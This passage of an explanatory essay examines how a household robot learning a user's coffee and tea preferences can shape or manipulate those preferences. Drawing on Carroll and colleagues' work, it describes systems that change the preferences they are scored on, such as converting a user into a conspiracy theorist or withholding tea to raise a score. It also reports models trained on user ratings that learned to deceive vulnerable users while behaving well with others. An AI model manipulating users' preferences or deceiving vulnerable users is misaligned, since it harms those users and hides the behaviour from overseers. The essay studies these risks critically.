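The values included following the owner's commands and serving the owner's interests, which conflict over the coffee. But Han and colleagues told the scene generator to avoid dilemmas that rested only on earlier agreements or invisible preferences, so the benchmark doesn't test promises like Sunday's. Most of the models were also small, and the study left out general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which may do better. Until somebody tests this, it would be safer to have an ordinary program check the clock and apply the policy she chose.

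### When there may be no settled preference

Both arguments about the coffee assume that the user has definite preferences and the robot only has to choose between them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a view that challenges this assumption: people often construct a preference when asked for it, so the way of asking helps determine the answer.

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had people choose between pairs of bets and also price each bet. As an illustration, one bet might offer a 90% chance of $4 and the other a 20% chance of $18. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, so the large prize has the most influence on the price. She has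 no such starting point when she chooses between the bets.

If people looked up their preferences, the two methods should rank the bets in the same order. Slovic therefore asks in what sense preferences exist. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews similar reversals, in which people rank options differently when they see them side by side than when they see them one at a time. Simon (2008) notes that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

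A robot that treats every answer as a report of a fixed preference has a problem, because a user's answers can depend on how the question is asked. She may choose coffee when the robot holds out both tins but rate tea higher when it asks her to score each drink out of ten, and neither answer is necessarily a mistake.

But the robot only needs a rule that predicts which drink she will be glad of, not a hidden ranking of drinks, and it can check those predictions at breakfast. Such a rule can still work when her choices reverse, because the reversals are systematic. If she reliably picks coffee when she sees both tins, the robot can treat the way it offers drinks as part of the context. Some preferences are probably too strong for the wording to matter, such as a user's preference for coffee when tea makes her sick. For weaker ones, the robot should record that she is undecided instead of forcing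 her answers into a rule.

Answers that vary over time are harder to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns moral judgments, points out that people's answers may shift gradually because they are still working out what they think. Later answers would then deserve more weight. If the variation is only noise, the latest answer is no better than the first. The robot should therefore be cautious about the user's first answer to a question she has never considered, such as whether she likes tea at ten at night.

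The robot can also word its questions to match the situation the user will face. If it plans to bring one drink without showing her the alternatives, it should ask about that drink alone. If it will offer a choice, it should ask her to choose. For an important rule, it can ask in two ways on different days and treat the preference as settled only if the answers agree. It should also store each question with its answer.

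A few words in a question can draw attention to consequences. In one experiment on robot learning, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changes "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where a path leads as well as what happens along it. The robot could likewise ask on Tuesday, "Would you like coffee, given that you're up at six tomorrow?" The question is fair if she has asked for such reminders, but it also pushes her towards "no".

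A robot could use that power to get the answers that suit it. *Reward function learning the value function* considers a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its owner wants it to cook or to wash. Ideally, the robot's actions wouldn't influence which goal it ends up with. According to the series, many of the same benefits come from a weaker condition, roughly that the robot can't push the outcome in a direction it can predict. A robot that asks about tea only when the user has just burned her tongue doesn't meet this condition.

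### How a robot can cause the dislike it records

The robot can affect a user's tastes as well as her answers. Suppose it wrongly concludes that she doesn't like tea and stops offering it. Nothing corrects the mistake, and she gets used to coffee. After six months she may really prefer coffee, and the robot's conclusion will have become true because the robot acted on it.

Carroll and colleagues give a formal account of such cases. In the usual mathematical model of a robot's decisions, one fixed reward function scores every action. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The robot's actions can change θ, so the designer has to decide which θ should judge each action *a*. Three of the options are:

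> Initial preference: add up R(θ₀, aₜ) over all steps t
>
> Current preference: add up R(θₜ, aₜ)
>
> Final preference: add up R(θ_end, aₜ)

The paper's main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see them, and he values each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each step with them at 100 and each step without them at −100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his original views. The table gives the totals over three steps.

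| Whose preference judges | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preference | 30 | −300 |
| His current preference at each step | 30 | 100 |
| His final preference | 30 | 300 |

If the system goes by the preferences Bob holds at each moment, it should turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the 200 points he gives it afterwards outweigh his first objection. If it goes by his final preference, it should convert him even if it has only one step, because only his view after the conversion counts. Going by his initial preference gives the right answer here, but only because he didn't start as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the system would have to keep him one, whatever he might think later.

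Following a person's initial preference can even turn them against it. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it while he is miserable.

A robot that follows the latest preference may have a reason to change that preference. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot making onion soup together, where the person comes to like whichever job they do. At first, the person likes only carrying out the finished soups. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so handling onions would give them more chances to enjoy the work. A robot that maximises their satisfaction, judged by their preferences at the time or at the end, might therefore block the plates until they give in and start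 handling onions. A robot that serves their initial preference might block the onions, in case they start to like them. A home robot that makes good coffee but poor tea, and is scored on how often its user enjoys her drink, can raise its score by withholding tea until she loses the taste for it.

### Can a better formula solve this?

According to Carroll and colleagues, Bob's two selves must score on the same scale before anyone can use their numbers to defend the current preference and conclude that converting him is best. Pettigrew's average needs the same assumption. The selves could also vote strategically. The original Bob could make his objection large enough to outweigh any number of later steps, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

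A second story shows why the scores alone aren't enough to decide the question. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob.

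Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help either. If outcomes are scored by Bob's current preferences, a system that considers only two steps doesn't try to convert him, because conversion is worthwhile only from the third. But a system that considers only one step will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their most careful proposal lets the system take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person could come to hold. For Bob and Diana, that leaves only doing nothing. The same happens with the coffee at eight, because Sunday's preference and Tuesday's conflict. But if the robot does nothing, she gets no coffee, so the robot ends up following Sunday's rule.

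"Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for measuring the influence of a robot that has stopped offering tea, because withholding tea may then not count as influence. A better baseline is a home with no robot, where she would open the cupboard every morning and see the tea.

### Living with influence

These examples are thought experiments, but similar behaviour has appeared in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that trained its robots on customers' ratings could therefore miss the problem if it looked only at average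 behaviour.

If a robot influences a user's preferences, her later approval doesn't prove that the influence was acceptable. People sometimes judge a nudge by whether the recipient is glad afterwards. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Sunstein objected that she may be glad only because the nudge changed her values. The robot also can't always assume that a newer preference is better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this assumption is reasonable when people have learned something, but not when their preferences have merely drifted.

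Some later work accepts that AI systems will influence people and asks how to govern that influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying preferences is an inadequate goal, because a system can achieve it by shaping what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that systems with more power over people's preferences should face stronger requirements for disclosure, for ways to contest and reverse their influence, and for people's approval on reflection. In the kitchen, the robot could tell her, "I stopped offering tea in April. Shall I start again?" It could also put tea back on the tray for a week before asking, so that she isn't judging from memory.

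Waiting for her to complain wouldn't be enough. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the instructions for classifying chatbot conversations are to look for users who later feel "talked into" a moral position, and to require explicit evidence that the AI caused the change. That standard is sensible for conversations, but a user who has slowly lost the habit of drinking tea may not have said anything that would count as evidence. The robot needs to log what it offered as well as what she chose. The fact that she hasn't had tea since April means much less if the robot stopped offering it that month.
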